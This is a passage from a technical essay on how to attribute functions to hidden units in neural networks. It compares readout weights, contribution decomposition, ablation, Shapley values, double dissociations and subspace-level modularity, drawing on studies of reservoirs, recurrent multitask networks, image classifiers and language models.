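A contribution is more than a convenient product. With a linear last layer, it is exactly what an output loses when someone silences the unit and holds all the others fixed. The proof takes two lines. Before the removal of unit j, with b_k as the output's bias,

y_k = b_k + w_kj r_j + Σ_{i≠j} w_ki r_i

Setting r_j to zero removes the middle term and leaves the others unchanged, so the loss is w_kj r_j. For a group of units, the losses add.

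For a readout fitted by least squares, the result extends to the error. Let e be the output's error at each time step. Least squares makes the sum of e r_j over the training data zero for every unit j, since otherwise a small change in w_kj would reduce the error. Silencing unit j changes each error from e to e − w_kj r_j, so the total squared error rises by

w_kj² Σ r_j²

On the training data, removing a unit without refitting the readout increases an output's squared error by exactly the sum of the unit's squared contributions to that output. A ridge penalty λ adds only 2λw_kj² to this increase.

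The equality has four limits.

- **Other hidden units.** If the silenced unit feeds other hidden units, their activity changes too. In a reservoir, the contribution therefore measures the loss from cutting the unit's readout connection, which can differ from the loss from silencing the unit.
- **A curved output.** With a sigmoid output, which squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1, the same contribution can have very different effects. Removing a contribution of 2 from a sum of 6 lowers the output from 0.998 to 0.982, but removing it from a sum of 1 lowers the output from 0.73 to 0.27.
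- **Refitting.** If the researcher fits the readout again after the removal, other units with similar activity can take over some of the work.
- **The replacement value.** Fixing a unit at its average instead of at zero removes only the variation in its contribution, so a unit with high but steady activity looks important in one test and useless in the other.

Even with a sigmoid output, contributions can predict when removing a hidden unit will change the answer. In *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, Bullinaria divides each contribution by the total input to the output unit, including its threshold. If the ratio exceeds 1, removing that contribution reverses the sign of the total, and an output trained to give near-binary answers flips. In one simple model, every pattern depended on at least one such contribution when the network had the minimum number of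 hidden units, but no pattern did when it had more than about 150. A unit can therefore make a sizeable contribution without being needed for the final answer, because the other contributions are large enough to keep the sign of the total the same.

### Contributions in deeper networks

In a deep network, most hidden units have no readout weight. The natural substitute is the gradient ∂y/∂r_i, the rate at which the output changes with the unit's activity, which equals the readout weight when the last layer is linear. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea with a standard method that accumulates the gradient's effects in ten small steps as the input changes from a baseline to the actual image. In principle, the contributions of all the units in a layer then sum to the resulting change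 in the output, apart from the error of using finite steps.

Sanger's three-dimensional array would be enormous for a classifier with 1,000 outputs, so Melander and colleagues measured contributions only to the highest-scoring class for each image. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents data as combinations of a few recurring patterns, to find modes, their term for groups of channels that contribute together.

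Researchers computed contributions for 50,000 images in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. At every layer they studied, fewer channels contributed substantially than were substantially active. Contribution modes also identified channels that mattered for particular classes. Silencing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes most closely associated with black widow spiders, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Across classes, contribution modes identified the necessary channels more reliably than modes based on activity alone.

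The results from ViT-B, an image classifier with a different architecture, are weaker but more informative. In its main stream of features, activity modes followed the image classes more closely than contribution modes did. But in the deeper half of the network, silencing the channels in the activity modes hurt other classes more than the intended one. Evidently, activity can track what an image contains and still be a poor guide to what drives the network's answer.

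Melander and colleagues compared contributions with activity, but not with weights or gradients alone. Their experiments therefore support including a unit's effect on the output, which the outgoing-weight view also includes. The case for including activity as well rests more on the arithmetic and the rescaling argument. Because they focused on the top class, the method as they used it also doesn't give a unit's separate contribution to each output, which is needed to sort units into specific and shared groups.

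A single total for each unit can also hide opposing effects. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) divides each unit's contribution among the paths that run through it. For each path, the method multiplies the gradients along the connections and accumulates the product as the input moves from a baseline to its actual value. The contributions of the paths through a unit add up to the unit's contribution, and the contributions of all paths add up to the change in the output.

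Liu and colleagues applied the method to a network with three hidden layers of 128 units that recognised handwritten digits. One unit in the first hidden layer was active on images of a 3 but added almost nothing to the output for 3, because large positive and negative contributions nearly cancelled across its 16,384 paths to that output. The positive and negative totals were similar in size to those seen when the unit had a strong net effect. Such cancellation was common across the layer and appeared in networks trained from three different random starts. In a model of the mouse retina, they also found inhibitory paths that became active just as excitatory ones peaked. However, the model's fit to real cells was uneven, with a median correlation of 0.42 across 36 cells.

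They also show that when a network multiplies its signals, a path's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. Their example computes a + b − ab, which equals 1 when a and b are both 1. The two direct paths contribute 1 each and the two paths through the product contribute −0.5 each, so the contributions sum to the output. But blocking either path through the product removes the whole product and raises the output by 1. Measured by removal, each of these paths therefore has an effect of −1, and the four effects sum to 0. The contributions in this example match the Shapley values, which average a path's effect over every combination of other paths present or absent, but they don't always. In the digit network, contributions closely followed the measured effects of blocking for the 100 strongest paths through the unit that had seemed silent.

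## The view that only removing units shows what they do

Calling a unit E-specific means predicting that silencing it will make output E worse without affecting output I. Readout weights and contributions are indirect evidence for that prediction, because both describe the intact network. On the removal view, the label is a causal claim, so researchers should test it by silencing the units and measuring the errors.

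In the late 1980s, Mozer and Smolensky argued in *Skeletonization* that a unit with large outgoing weights may still matter little. Its effects may cancel out, the units it feeds may be close to saturation or have small outgoing weights, or its activity may hardly vary. They therefore defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. In one test, input A alone was enough to get every answer right, while inputs B and C were only partly correlated with the answer. Training still gave B and C weights of 1.23 and 0.83, compared with 3.15 for A. Removing A raised the error by 5.36, but removing B or C hardly changed it.

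Neuroscientists have a further reason to intervene. *Connectomes* (2026) explains that a map of the brain's wiring shows which neurons can affect one another, but that the strength of those effects is "recoverable only by perturbation". This reason is weaker for artificial networks, because researchers know every weight. They can calculate the effect of removing a unit from the weights and the inputs, and silencing the unit is the easiest way to do so.

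### A test for the readout groups

A test of the four groups in a reservoir with outputs E and I could go as follows.

1. Run the intact network on inputs that played no part in training, and record the error on each output.
2. Hold every unit in one group at zero throughout the run, so that it stops driving other hidden units as well as the outputs. Keep the readout weights as they were and record how much each error rises.
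3. Do the same with many randomly chosen groups of the same size.
4. Fit the readout again on the training data without the silenced units, and measure both errors again, for the random groups too.
5. Repeat the procedure for the other groups.

If the labels are right, silencing the E-specific units should raise E's error more than silencing almost any random group does, without doing unusual damage to I. Silencing the I-specific units should do the same to I without unusual damage to E, which would complete a double dissociation. Silencing the shared units should damage both outputs, and silencing the peripheral units should do less damage than silencing random groups. The same procedure works for directions of activity, which Saha and colleagues test this way, and for masks that switch off selected weights.

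Damage to both outputs is the hardest result to interpret. *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) silenced each hidden unit, one at a time, in a network that repeats words. Without unit 49, the network made errors on up to 80% of words, both real and invented, because it stopped too early. A readout test might classify such a unit as shared, although unit 49 seems to have helped control output length more than the content of either kind of word.

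The test is also partly circular. Suppose the researcher cuts only the group's readout connections and lets the reservoir run as before. By the argument given earlier for a single unit, the squared error on output k over the training data then rises by

Σ_t (Σ_{i∈G} w_ki r_i(t))²

where G is the group, if the ridge penalty is negligible. Units selected for their small weights to I will therefore seldom do much damage to I. Silencing the units completely is more informative because it also removes their influence on the rest of the reservoir. Running both versions would separate the two effects.

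The choice of random groups also matters. In Yadav's reservoirs, each output may read only about half of the candidate units. A random group from the whole network would include many units that E cannot read, so removing the E-specific group would too easily have the larger effect on E. Random groups drawn only from units that E can read would be a harder comparison.

Refitting the readout after silencing units changes what the test measures. Suppose two units carry exactly the same signal, the target is that signal, and ridge regression has given each unit a weight of about 0.5. Silencing one unit halves the output, which leaves a squared error equal to a quarter of the target's variance. After refitting, the remaining unit has a weight of about 1 and the error almost disappears. The test now measures whether the information exists elsewhere in the reservoir, rather than what the present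 readout uses. Refitting can also produce a solution that the original network never used, so a group may be essential to the present readout even if the error after refitting is small.

Yadav reports no test of whether a unit's label predicts the damage from removing it. Such a test would be easy, since the networks average 66 units. The growth algorithm already removes single units when it prunes, and every deletion it rejected must have raised the error on E, on I or on both. A record of which error rose would be direct evidence about the unit's label, but the paper does not report these errors by group. The algorithm may also never have tried to delete many of the surviving units, because each round of pruning makes only a limited number of attempts.

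### Redundancy and the Shapley value

Silencing units one at a time fails when units can replace each other. In the earlier example of two identical units, suppose we refit the readout after each removal and score the network 1 if it produces the output and 0 if it doesn't. Removing either unit alone leaves the score at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0, so single ablations would suggest that neither unit matters. *Lost in translation* describes this as a general feature of complex systems, in which a factor is often a necessary part of one sufficient set of causes, while other sets would also have produced the effect.

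*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found a unit in a language model that distinguished function words, such as "the", from content words. Silencing the unit's output changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible amount. But removing the corresponding direction of activity from the whole layer harmed the predictions 148 times as much as removing a random direction.

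Removing a unit can therefore be harmless for more than one reason. Mozer and Smolensky could often remove a hidden unit without raising the error above their training criterion, even with no retraining. They took this as a sign that the network had not spread its solution over all the units. It could equally mean that the solution was spread so widely that no single unit mattered much.

The Shapley value deals with redundancy by averaging over many combinations of removals. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the 1950s as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort fairly. Let v(S) be the network's performance when only the units in the set S are active. Start with no units and add them back one at a time in some order. A unit's Shapley value is the average improvement when it joins, over all possible orders:

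φ_i = (1/n!) Σ_orders [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of units, and S contains the units that come before unit i in the order. With two identical units, whichever joins first adds 1 and the other adds 0. Each unit comes first in half the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) states that only the Shapley value satisfies four conditions together. The units' values add up to the whole network's performance. Interchangeable units have equal values. A unit that never changes the performance has a value of zero. If the performance measure is the sum of two others, each unit's value is the sum of its values for those two. The last condition makes the Shapley value convenient for networks with several outputs, because a unit's value for E and I combined is its value for E plus its value for I.

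The table compares three pairs of units.

| Pair | Performance with neither, either one, both | Loss from removing one | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable | 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Independent | 0, 1/2, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Both needed | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1/2 | +1 |

The Shapley value correctly gives the interchangeable units some credit, but it is 1/2 in every row, so it doesn't show how the units work together. The interaction column shows this as the pair's performance minus the sum of what each unit achieves without the other.

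A network of 66 units has 2^66 possible sets, about 7 × 10^19, which is too many to test, so researchers sample random orders of the units instead. A thousand orders would take about 66,000 runs, which is feasible for a small reservoir. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses Shapley values to choose which units to keep when a network has limited capacity, because they rank units on a continuous scale instead of giving a yes or no for each.

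### Every unit and connection in a game player

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single removals with Shapley values in a small network that played the arcade game Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm had chosen the network's connections. The network received 12 numbers summarising two frames of the game and had six outputs, one for each possible action. Its average score was 337, against 148 for random play and 1,652 for people. Fakhar and Hilgetag removed every unit and every connection one at a time, then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders.

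The single removals gave contradictory results for unit 0, the output for taking no action. Silencing it, which also disabled all 11 of its connections, had almost no effect on the score. But cutting just one of those connections, the unit's inhibitory connection to itself, lowered the score more than any other single removal.

The cause was input unit −4, which excited unit 0. In the intact network, self-inhibition kept unit 0's activity low. Without that inhibition, unit 0 won the competition among the outputs too often and the player did nothing. Cutting the connection from unit −4 as well restored the score. Neuroscientists call this a paradoxical lesion effect, in which a second lesion repairs the damage done by an earlier one.

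Unit 0 had the highest Shapley value of any unit in the network, and unit −4 had a negative one. Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that removing elements one at a time gives biased results. Their analysis of the connections supports this well, since single removals missed the harmful role of the connection from −4 to 0. Unit 0's top rank is harder to interpret, because the otherwise intact network performs perfectly well without it. The damage from cutting its self-inhibition alone also can't explain the rank, since removing unit 0 always removed its self-inhibition too.

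The two methods disagree partly because they measure different things. When units are added in random order, each is equally likely to join at any position, so on average half of the others are missing when it joins. The Shapley value therefore measures a unit's importance across many badly damaged networks, whereas removing a single unit measures its importance to the intact network. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* raises a similar concern about brain experiments, where adding or removing activity may produce states that never occur naturally, and this concern is more serious when half a network is removed.

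### Causal contributions in a reservoir

Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, applied the method to an echo state network with 36 tanh units and one linear output. The network learned from 2,500 steps of data to continue the Mackey-Glass series, a standard chaotic signal. It then ran with its own output feeding back into the reservoir and achieved a mean squared error of 0.0049.

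Fakhar and colleagues used the output signal, rather than accuracy, as the performance v. Each unit therefore had a causal contribution at every time step, and the 36 contributions added up to the output. They first checked the method on 30 sine waves that fed a single artificial neuron. When the neuron added the waves, each wave's contribution was identical to the wave. When it doubled the sum, the contributions doubled. When it passed the sum through a tanh function, the contributions became distorted, because the effect of one wave depended on the others.

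In the reservoir, a unit's activity was a poor predictor of its causal contribution. The two were positively correlated for some units, negatively correlated for others, and unrelated for others. Three units chosen to illustrate these cases had very similar activity but quite different contributions. The activity of unit 32 stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007, yet its contribution was large.

Readout weights explained some of the difference. Unit 22, which had the largest absolute weight, varied little in its activity but a lot in its contribution. Unit 12, with the smallest weight, showed the opposite, and a unit with the median weight fell in between. Fakhar and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis with 50 random seeds.

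This is encouraging for classification by readout weight, because the unit with the largest weight had a large causal effect. However, the comparison measures how strongly the network amplifies a unit's activity, which is not quite the same as how much the unit matters. It would be more useful to compare a unit's causal contribution with its direct contribution (weight times activity), which the paper does not do. Summed over all units, both give the same output, so any difference for a particular unit would come from its effects on the rest of the network and from any refitting.

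Fakhar and colleagues refitted the readout after each removal to keep the damaged networks stable, so a unit's causal contribution includes the effect of changes in the other units' weights. They report that omitting this step did not change the overall pattern. Chaos may be a bigger problem than refitting. Removing any unit slightly alters the output, which feeds back into the reservoir, and the damaged network may then drift far from the original. A large contribution could partly reflect this drift, which might help to explain why the nearly silent unit 32 appeared influential. But activity and contribution also differed in a second network, with 100 units, that produced sine waves at a frequency set by its input. The exact course of the signal did not matter there, so drift is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

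Yadav's reservoirs do not have the feedback problem because their outputs do not return to the network. They also have two outputs, so units specific to one output can be distinguished from shared units. This was not possible in the two networks that Fakhar and colleagues studied, which each had only one output. Fakhar and colleagues suggest measuring contributions to each task in a network that performs several. In Yadav's reservoirs, that would give each unit one Shapley value for E and one for I, which could replace the two readout weights in the classification.

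### Double dissociations without modules

Suppose silencing the E-specific and I-specific units as groups produces a clean double dissociation. The traditional inference would be that the network contains a separate component for each output. *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks* explains that this inference assumes the system consists of discrete components, each with its own function, which damage can affect separately; a network need not be built that way.

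Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, studied a network that read words aloud through their meanings. Removing connections between the letter units and the hidden units mainly impaired abstract words. Removing connections to a set of "clean-up" units, which helped the network settle on the right meaning, mainly impaired concrete words. Neither set of connections was reserved for one type of word. As *Commentary on Thomas* explains, the concrete words had more semantic features, so they made better use of the recurrent connections and depended less on the feedforward ones.

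Chance can also produce a double dissociation. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single mechanism in which apparent double dissociations were the tails of a bell curve. Among many random lesions, a few will happen to hurt one function most and a few will hurt another most. Plaut also warned against relying on single cases, because equally severe lesions could have different effects. The random groups in the test above guard against this.

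Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, defends a more limited version of the traditional inference. In sufficiently large networks that spread processing over many units, Bullinaria found only single dissociations after controlling for other factors. The items a network learned first usually survived the most damage, whether the damage came from removing hidden units, removing connections or shrinking all the weights. Apparent double dissociations often came from networks so small that individual units acted as modules, and disappeared in larger networks.

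The amount of damage can also mislead. Bullinaria's *Dissociation in Connectionist Systems* describes a network that learned regular and irregular items, some of which appeared 20 times as often as others. With mild damage, it did better on frequent irregular items than on rare regular ones, but with more damage the order reversed. Two copies of the same network with different amounts of the same damage would therefore appear to show a double dissociation.

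Researchers testing Yadav's groups should silence equal numbers of I-specific and E-specific units, and try several numbers, because the I-specific groups are slightly larger on average. The networks are also small, so single units may have large effects. Such effects would be a real property of the network itself, but an artefact if the network were a model of a brain with far more neurons.

Bullinaria accepts Plaut's result and attributes the disagreement mostly to the word "module". The two sets of connections mattered to different degrees for the two types of word, and that was enough to produce opposite effects. This supports a modest interpretation of the readout labels, in which a double dissociation would show that E depends more on one group and I on another, but not that either group produces its output alone.

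Removing a unit can also fail to show everything it responds to. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, silenced each hidden unit in turn and compared the errors with the unit's responses in the intact network. In a network trained on logic problems, silencing unit 5 caused errors only on "if … then" problems, and silencing unit 6 caused errors only on "not both" problems. This is a double dissociation, yet unit 5 responded to both kinds of problem. Medler and colleagues conclude that double dissociations require some specialisation among the units, but that the pattern of errors need not match it.

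Chater argues that researchers must judge each inference from damage to structure on its own merits, and a study that Fakhar and Hilgetag describe shows why. Jonas and Kording disabled every transistor in a simulated microprocessor, one at a time, and found that some were necessary for starting particular games. None of those transistors was specific to a game, because each performed a simple operation that some games happened to need. Units whose removal damages only E could likewise do something general, such as holding a trace of the last pulse, that E happens to need more than I does.

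## The view that functions belong to directions of activity, not to units

The three accounts so far all assign roles to units or groups of units, but differ in how they find those roles. On the population view, it is a mistake to start with units, because each output responds to the whole network's activity along one direction, which need not correspond to any single unit.

### Two shared units, two separate outputs

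Take two hidden units with activities r₁ and r₂, and let the outputs read them as follows:

y_E = (r₁ + r₂)/√2

y_I = (r₁ − r₂)/√2

All four readout weights have a magnitude of 0.71, so any rule that ignores their signs classifies both units as shared. But the readout directions for outputs E and I, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, are perpendicular. Output E depends only on the sum of the two units' activities, and output I depends only on their difference.

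Removing a direction w of length 1 from the activity r means subtracting the part of r that lies along w, which leaves r − (w·r)w. The table compares this with silencing units when the activities are 3 and 1.

| Intervention | Resulting activity | y_E | y_I |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| Silence unit 1 | (0, 1) | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Silence unit 2 | (3, 0) | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Remove E's direction | (1, −1) | 0 | 1.41 |
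| Remove I's direction | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 0 |

Silencing either unit changes both outputs, but removing either direction eliminates one output and leaves the other unchanged. A shared unit therefore does not imply a shared computation. Both units would also be labelled shared if outputs I and E had the same weights, in which case the outputs would be identical.

A change of coordinates makes the separation visible. Let z₁ be the sum divided by √2 and z₂ the difference divided by √2. Output E now reads only z₁ and output I only z₂, as if the network had one E-specific and one I-specific unit. More generally, for any readout matrix W and any invertible matrix Q,

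W r = (W Q⁻¹)(Q r)

so the readout equation alone gives no reason to prefer the original units to any other set of axes. Ostojic and Fusi use the word "geometry" for properties that survive a rotation of activity space, and "modularity" for groups of neurons whose activity lies along particular axes. Readout labels concern the second, and the separation in the example belongs to the first.

The same algebra also limits what a separation can prove. Unless two outputs have proportional readout weights, it is always possible to remove one and leave the other unchanged, even if their directions are far from perpendicular. Suppose the directions of outputs E and I are only 10° apart and the activity has length 1 along E's direction. Removing E without changing I means subtracting a vector perpendicular to I's direction, which increases the activity's length to 5.7. We therefore learn little about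 the network from the fact that two outputs can be separated at the readout. Whether they can be separated becomes an empirical question when the activity also determines what the network does next, as it does in a recurrent network.

### Clusters that do not line up with units

In 2019 Yang and colleagues trained single recurrent networks on 20 related cognitive tasks and found clusters of units. Silencing a cluster impaired tasks that shared a computation and spared others. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) examines networks trained on 15 tasks and attributes these findings to dynamical motifs, which are recurring patterns of activity that each carry out one computation. A motif is organised around fixed points, states at which the activity would stay if the input did not change. For example, tasks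 that required memory for an angle shared a ring of fixed points, with each position on the ring representing an angle.

In a network trained to remember a direction and report it later, the ring of fixed points that held the memory lay at right angles to the readout during the delay, so the memory did not affect the output. When the signal to respond arrived, the ring rotated so that the output could read it. The readout weights stayed the same throughout, so they could not be used to distinguish storing the direction from reporting it. In a 15-task network, silencing one cluster largely prevented this rotation and reduced performance only on tasks with a delayed response. It hardly moved the fixed points in the earlier period, when the stimulus was present.

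Networks could learn a new task without changing their readout weights. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on two tasks that together contained the motifs needed for a third. The networks then learned the third task by adjusting only the input weights that signalled it, about as quickly as networks already trained on all 14 other tasks.

The methods of the 2019 study found no clear clusters among units with a tanh activation function. Driscoll and colleagues measured how much each unit's activity varied in each period of each task, across 48 network designs. When activity could not be negative, many units varied substantially in only a few periods. Tanh units did not show this sparsity, but the task periods with similar patterns of variance were the same as in the other networks. They concluded that tanh networks also contain clusters, along directions of activity that do not match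 individual units. This evidence is indirect, because similar patterns of variance do not establish that the network depends on those directions.

More recent work on decision-making describes networks in the same terms. In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, 20 networks each learned five choice tasks. The networks used largely overlapping subspaces for four of the tasks and a nearly perpendicular one for the fifth, which placed special demands on working memory.

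### Searching for directions that separate two functions

Saha and colleagues tested the idea by ablation. They multiply the list of hidden activities, h, by a matrix Q and divide the result into three parts:

Q h = [z_A, z_B, z_res]

The first part is for function A, the second for function B, and the third for everything else. The paper defines three levels of modularity by what Q may do.

- At the **unit level**, Q may only reorder the units, so each part consists of whole units.
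- At the **orthogonal level**, Q may rotate the axes but must keep them perpendicular.
- At the **linear level**, Q may also stretch and shear the space. A limit on the ratio between its largest and smallest stretch discourages extreme solutions like the one with directions 10° apart.

Each level includes the previous one, because reordering is a special case of rotation, and rotation is a special case of an invertible linear map.

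To find Q in recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues attach a new linear readout to z_A and another to z_B. They then adjust Q and both readouts together to minimise

L(f_A(z_A), y_A) + L(f_B(z_B), y_B) + λ L_reg

where f_A and f_B are the new readouts, y_A and y_B are the correct outputs, L measures the error, and the last term enforces the limits on Q. This makes each part sufficient for its own task. It does not ensure that the network needs that part, or that the part is useless for the other task.

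The ablation tests both. At every time step, Saha and colleagues transform the activity with Q, set z_A or z_B to zero, transform the result back with Q⁻¹ and let the network continue. They measure accuracy on 500 held-out trials of each task and summarise the result with a double dissociation index:

DDI = max(min(S_A, S_B) − max(C_A, C_B), 0)

S_A and S_B are the intended losses, the drops in accuracy on each task when its own part is missing. C_A and C_B are the collateral losses, the drops when the other task's part is missing. If the intended losses are 0.6 and 0.5 and the collateral losses are 0.1 and 0.2, the index is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The index approaches 1 for a perfect dissociation.

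For comparison, they also calculate each unit's fractional task variance, a measure from the 2019 study:

FTV_i = (Var_A(i) − Var_B(i)) / (Var_A(i) + Var_B(i))

Var_A(i) is the variance of unit i's activity across trials of task A. The measure runs from −1 for a unit that varies only in task B to +1 for one that varies only in task A. Saha and colleagues count a unit as specialised if the absolute value of its score exceeds 0.5, which means its variance in one task is more than three times its variance in the other.

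Each network had 256 units and learned 11 tasks, reaching more than 95% accuracy on every task. The main comparison used two tasks with little in common. In "Anti", the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In "DM1", it reports which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks used softplus, a smooth function whose output is always positive, and the others used tanh.

| Measure | Softplus | Tanh |
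|---|---|---|
| Specialised units | 74% | 30% |
| DDI, unit level | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| DDI, orthogonal level | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| DDI, linear level | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh result is what the population view predicts. Groups of units chosen by their task variance gave no double dissociation, although 30% of the units counted as specialised. A more thorough search for the best groups of units raised the index only to 0.08, so the crude ranking was not the main problem. Rotation alone raised it to 0.37. In the softplus network, the units already separated the tasks fairly well, and other directions improved on them only modestly. The index could fall slightly, from 0.73 to 0.70, because the search optimises sufficiency, which is not what the index measures.

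However, this experiment does not directly test readout labels. Anti and DM1 use the same output units, and a separate input specifies the task, so classification by readout weight could not have sorted the units by task. The experiment supports the general claim that functions can be separable when units are not, but it does not show how often this happens with two outputs like E and I.

In a second experiment, ten tanh networks received evidence about motion and colour together and had to report one or the other, depending on a context signal. Linear maps separated the two functions, but neither groups of units nor rotations did at any subspace size from 2 to 50 dimensions.

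| Part removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

Guessing between two possible answers gives 50% accuracy, so removing the motion subspace left the networks almost unable to judge motion. Removing everything outside the two subspaces lowered accuracy on both judgements by about 15 percentage points, so the networks still relied on activity that served both functions, even after a successful separation.

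A direction can carry information about a variable without being necessary for the decision, so directions should be tested by ablation, just as units are. Saha and colleagues used regression to find the single direction that best predicted the motion evidence, and another for colour. These directions accounted for 77% and 76% of the variance in the evidence, but removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

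They also applied the three levels to image classifiers and language models. In Swin-Base, an image classifier, they looked for separate content and style subspaces. They then measured how much more often an image's nearest neighbours shared its style in the style subspace than in the content subspace. The ratio was 1.1 for groups of units, 7.2 after rotation and 16.1 after a general linear map. Syntax and meaning showed a broadly similar pattern in language models. These experiments compared what the subspaces contain but did not remove any of them, so they do not show that the models use the two kinds of information separately. In the ResNet family of image classifiers, the method largely failed to isolate style.

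### Could the search create the separation?

A more flexible search has more ways to reach a high score, and a linear map on 256 units has 65,536 entries to adjust. The procedure also saves the version of Q that scores best on a measure close to the final index. A higher score at the linear level might therefore reflect the flexibility of the search more than the organisation of the network.

Saha and colleagues compared the learned maps in the motion and colour networks, which had an average index of 0.261, with several controls. For each learned map, they tried 100 random maps with the same amounts of stretching, and these averaged 0.0009. Maps learned from shuffled targets averaged 0.010. None of the control maps matched the learned map for the same network.

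These controls rule out arbitrary maps, but they are fairly easy to beat. A random 15-dimensional subspace of a 256-dimensional space may contain little that either task needs, and an ablation that damages nothing has an index of zero. A harder test uses the correct targets for two tasks that share a computation. If flexibility alone explained the method's success, the search should have separated these tasks too, but it did not. For DM1 and a version with a delay between the stimuli, the best index from any linear setting was 0.052 in softplus networks and 0.000 in tanh networks. For DM1 and a version in which the network had to ignore some of the stimuli, it was 0.048 and 0.002. The method can evidently fail when two functions overlap, which makes its success on Anti and DM1 more convincing.

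A similar search on a reservoir should include a pair of outputs known to share a computation, as well as random directions. The random directions should carry as much variance as the learned ones, so that removing either kind disrupts the network by a similar amount.

### The same information, read with different signs

Even if many units carry the same information, two outputs can use it differently. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (Shu, 2026) tested both parts of this idea in image classifiers and language models.

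To test whether the information was common to many units, Shu divided a layer into four non-overlapping blocks. In one experiment, Shu slightly changed the background texture of 1,024 bird photographs without altering the bird. Each block's response to the change was much more similar to the remaining units' response for the same photograph than to their response for a different photograph with the same change. In the language models Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, any one block was enough to tell whether two named entities had the same attribute, on all 256 held-out pairs of names. Looking for the units that carry the information would not have divided these layers into functional groups.

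Shu then measured whether the units' contributions to an output reinforced or cancelled each other:

R = (Σ t)² / Σ t²

Each t is the signed effect of one unit or group on the output. Two groups with effects of 3 and 1 give R = 1.6, and two with effects of 3 and −1 give R = 0.4. R is above 1 when the effects reinforce each other and below 1 when they cancel.

In a classifier of pet breeds, Shu grouped the 512 units of the final layer by the sign of their weight to the predicted breed. Across 444 images, R averaged 0.91 for background changes and 1.09 for changes to the animal. The units therefore retained information about the background, but their opposite signs partly cancelled its effect on the answer. The result depends heavily on the grouping. When Shu treated every unit separately, R was 9.26 for the same background changes, because units with the same sign strongly reinforced one another.

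Shu also measured cancellation among four sets of paths through the vision transformer ViT-B/16. R was 0.284 for the background direction and 0.277 for random directions, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Cancellation is therefore not necessarily a special mechanism for ignoring backgrounds.

The experiment most relevant to unit labels used a later layer of the same model. Shu selected two groups of 384 units, each because it opposed the effect of a background change on one of two comparisons between bird species. On 264 new images, Shu weakened each group's response to the change by 10% and read both comparisons from the same output. The table shows how much the effect of the background change grew or shrank, in hundred-thousandths of a logit (the raw score for a class).

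| Weakened group | Coot against brambling | Black swan against ruffed grouse |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | +19.25 | −10.90 |
| Group B | −7.64 | +40.50 |

Weakening group A made the background matter more to the first comparison and less to the second, and weakening group B did the reverse. Group A therefore reduced the background's influence on the first answer and increased it on the second. The average effects were small, and only 97 of the 264 images showed group A's full pattern.

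Shu concludes that whether a group of units promotes or opposes a factor depends on the output as well as on the units. This counts against labels such as "background-suppressing unit", which mention no output. It is much less of a problem for readout weights, because each weight already belongs to a particular output. If anything, it strengthens the case for keeping the weights' signs.

The same change in activity can have different effects on even a single output. Shu made identical changes to Qwen2.5's activity under two wordings of a question, and the average effect on the choice between "red" and "blue" reversed, from +0.0065 to −0.0018 logits. In Llama-3.2, the effect was positive under both wordings. The weights were fixed, so the reversal in Qwen2.5 must come from how the rest of the prompt altered later processing. A reservoir with a linear readout cannot produce such a reversal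 at the final step, but it can through its recurrent connections.

### Why single units can still be meaningful

The argument from rotation assumes that the network treats all directions alike. This is true of a linear readout but not of the activation function, which acts on each unit separately. For example, ReLU turns the activity (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) to the sum-and-difference axes of the first example, it becomes (0, 1.41), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). A rotation that is harmless at the readout would therefore change the behaviour of the hidden layer.

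Single units are even more meaningful when activity can't be negative. Two patterns of activity, r and s, are perpendicular when Σ r_i s_i = 0. Since no term in this sum can be negative, every term must be zero, so no unit can be active in both patterns. With tanh, positive and negative terms can cancel, so perpendicular patterns can use the same units, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) do.

A network could avoid this restriction by raising every unit's activity by a constant, so that activity could both rise and fall. A training penalty on activity discourages this. Driscoll and colleagues argue that separate motifs tend to line up with units because activity is both non-negative and penalized. Ostojic and Fusi describe a similar argument for neurons, whose activity uses energy. The softplus and tanh results fit this explanation, although the two activation functions differ in more than the sign of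 their output.

The tanh units in Yadav's reservoirs allow the kind of cancellation that hides separate functions from a unit-level analysis, so the shared units may not indicate much shared computation. But the growth algorithm lets each output read only some of the units, which ties each readout direction to particular units in a way that ordinary training would not.

The readout weights would be enough for a first check. The cosine of the angle between the two readout directions is

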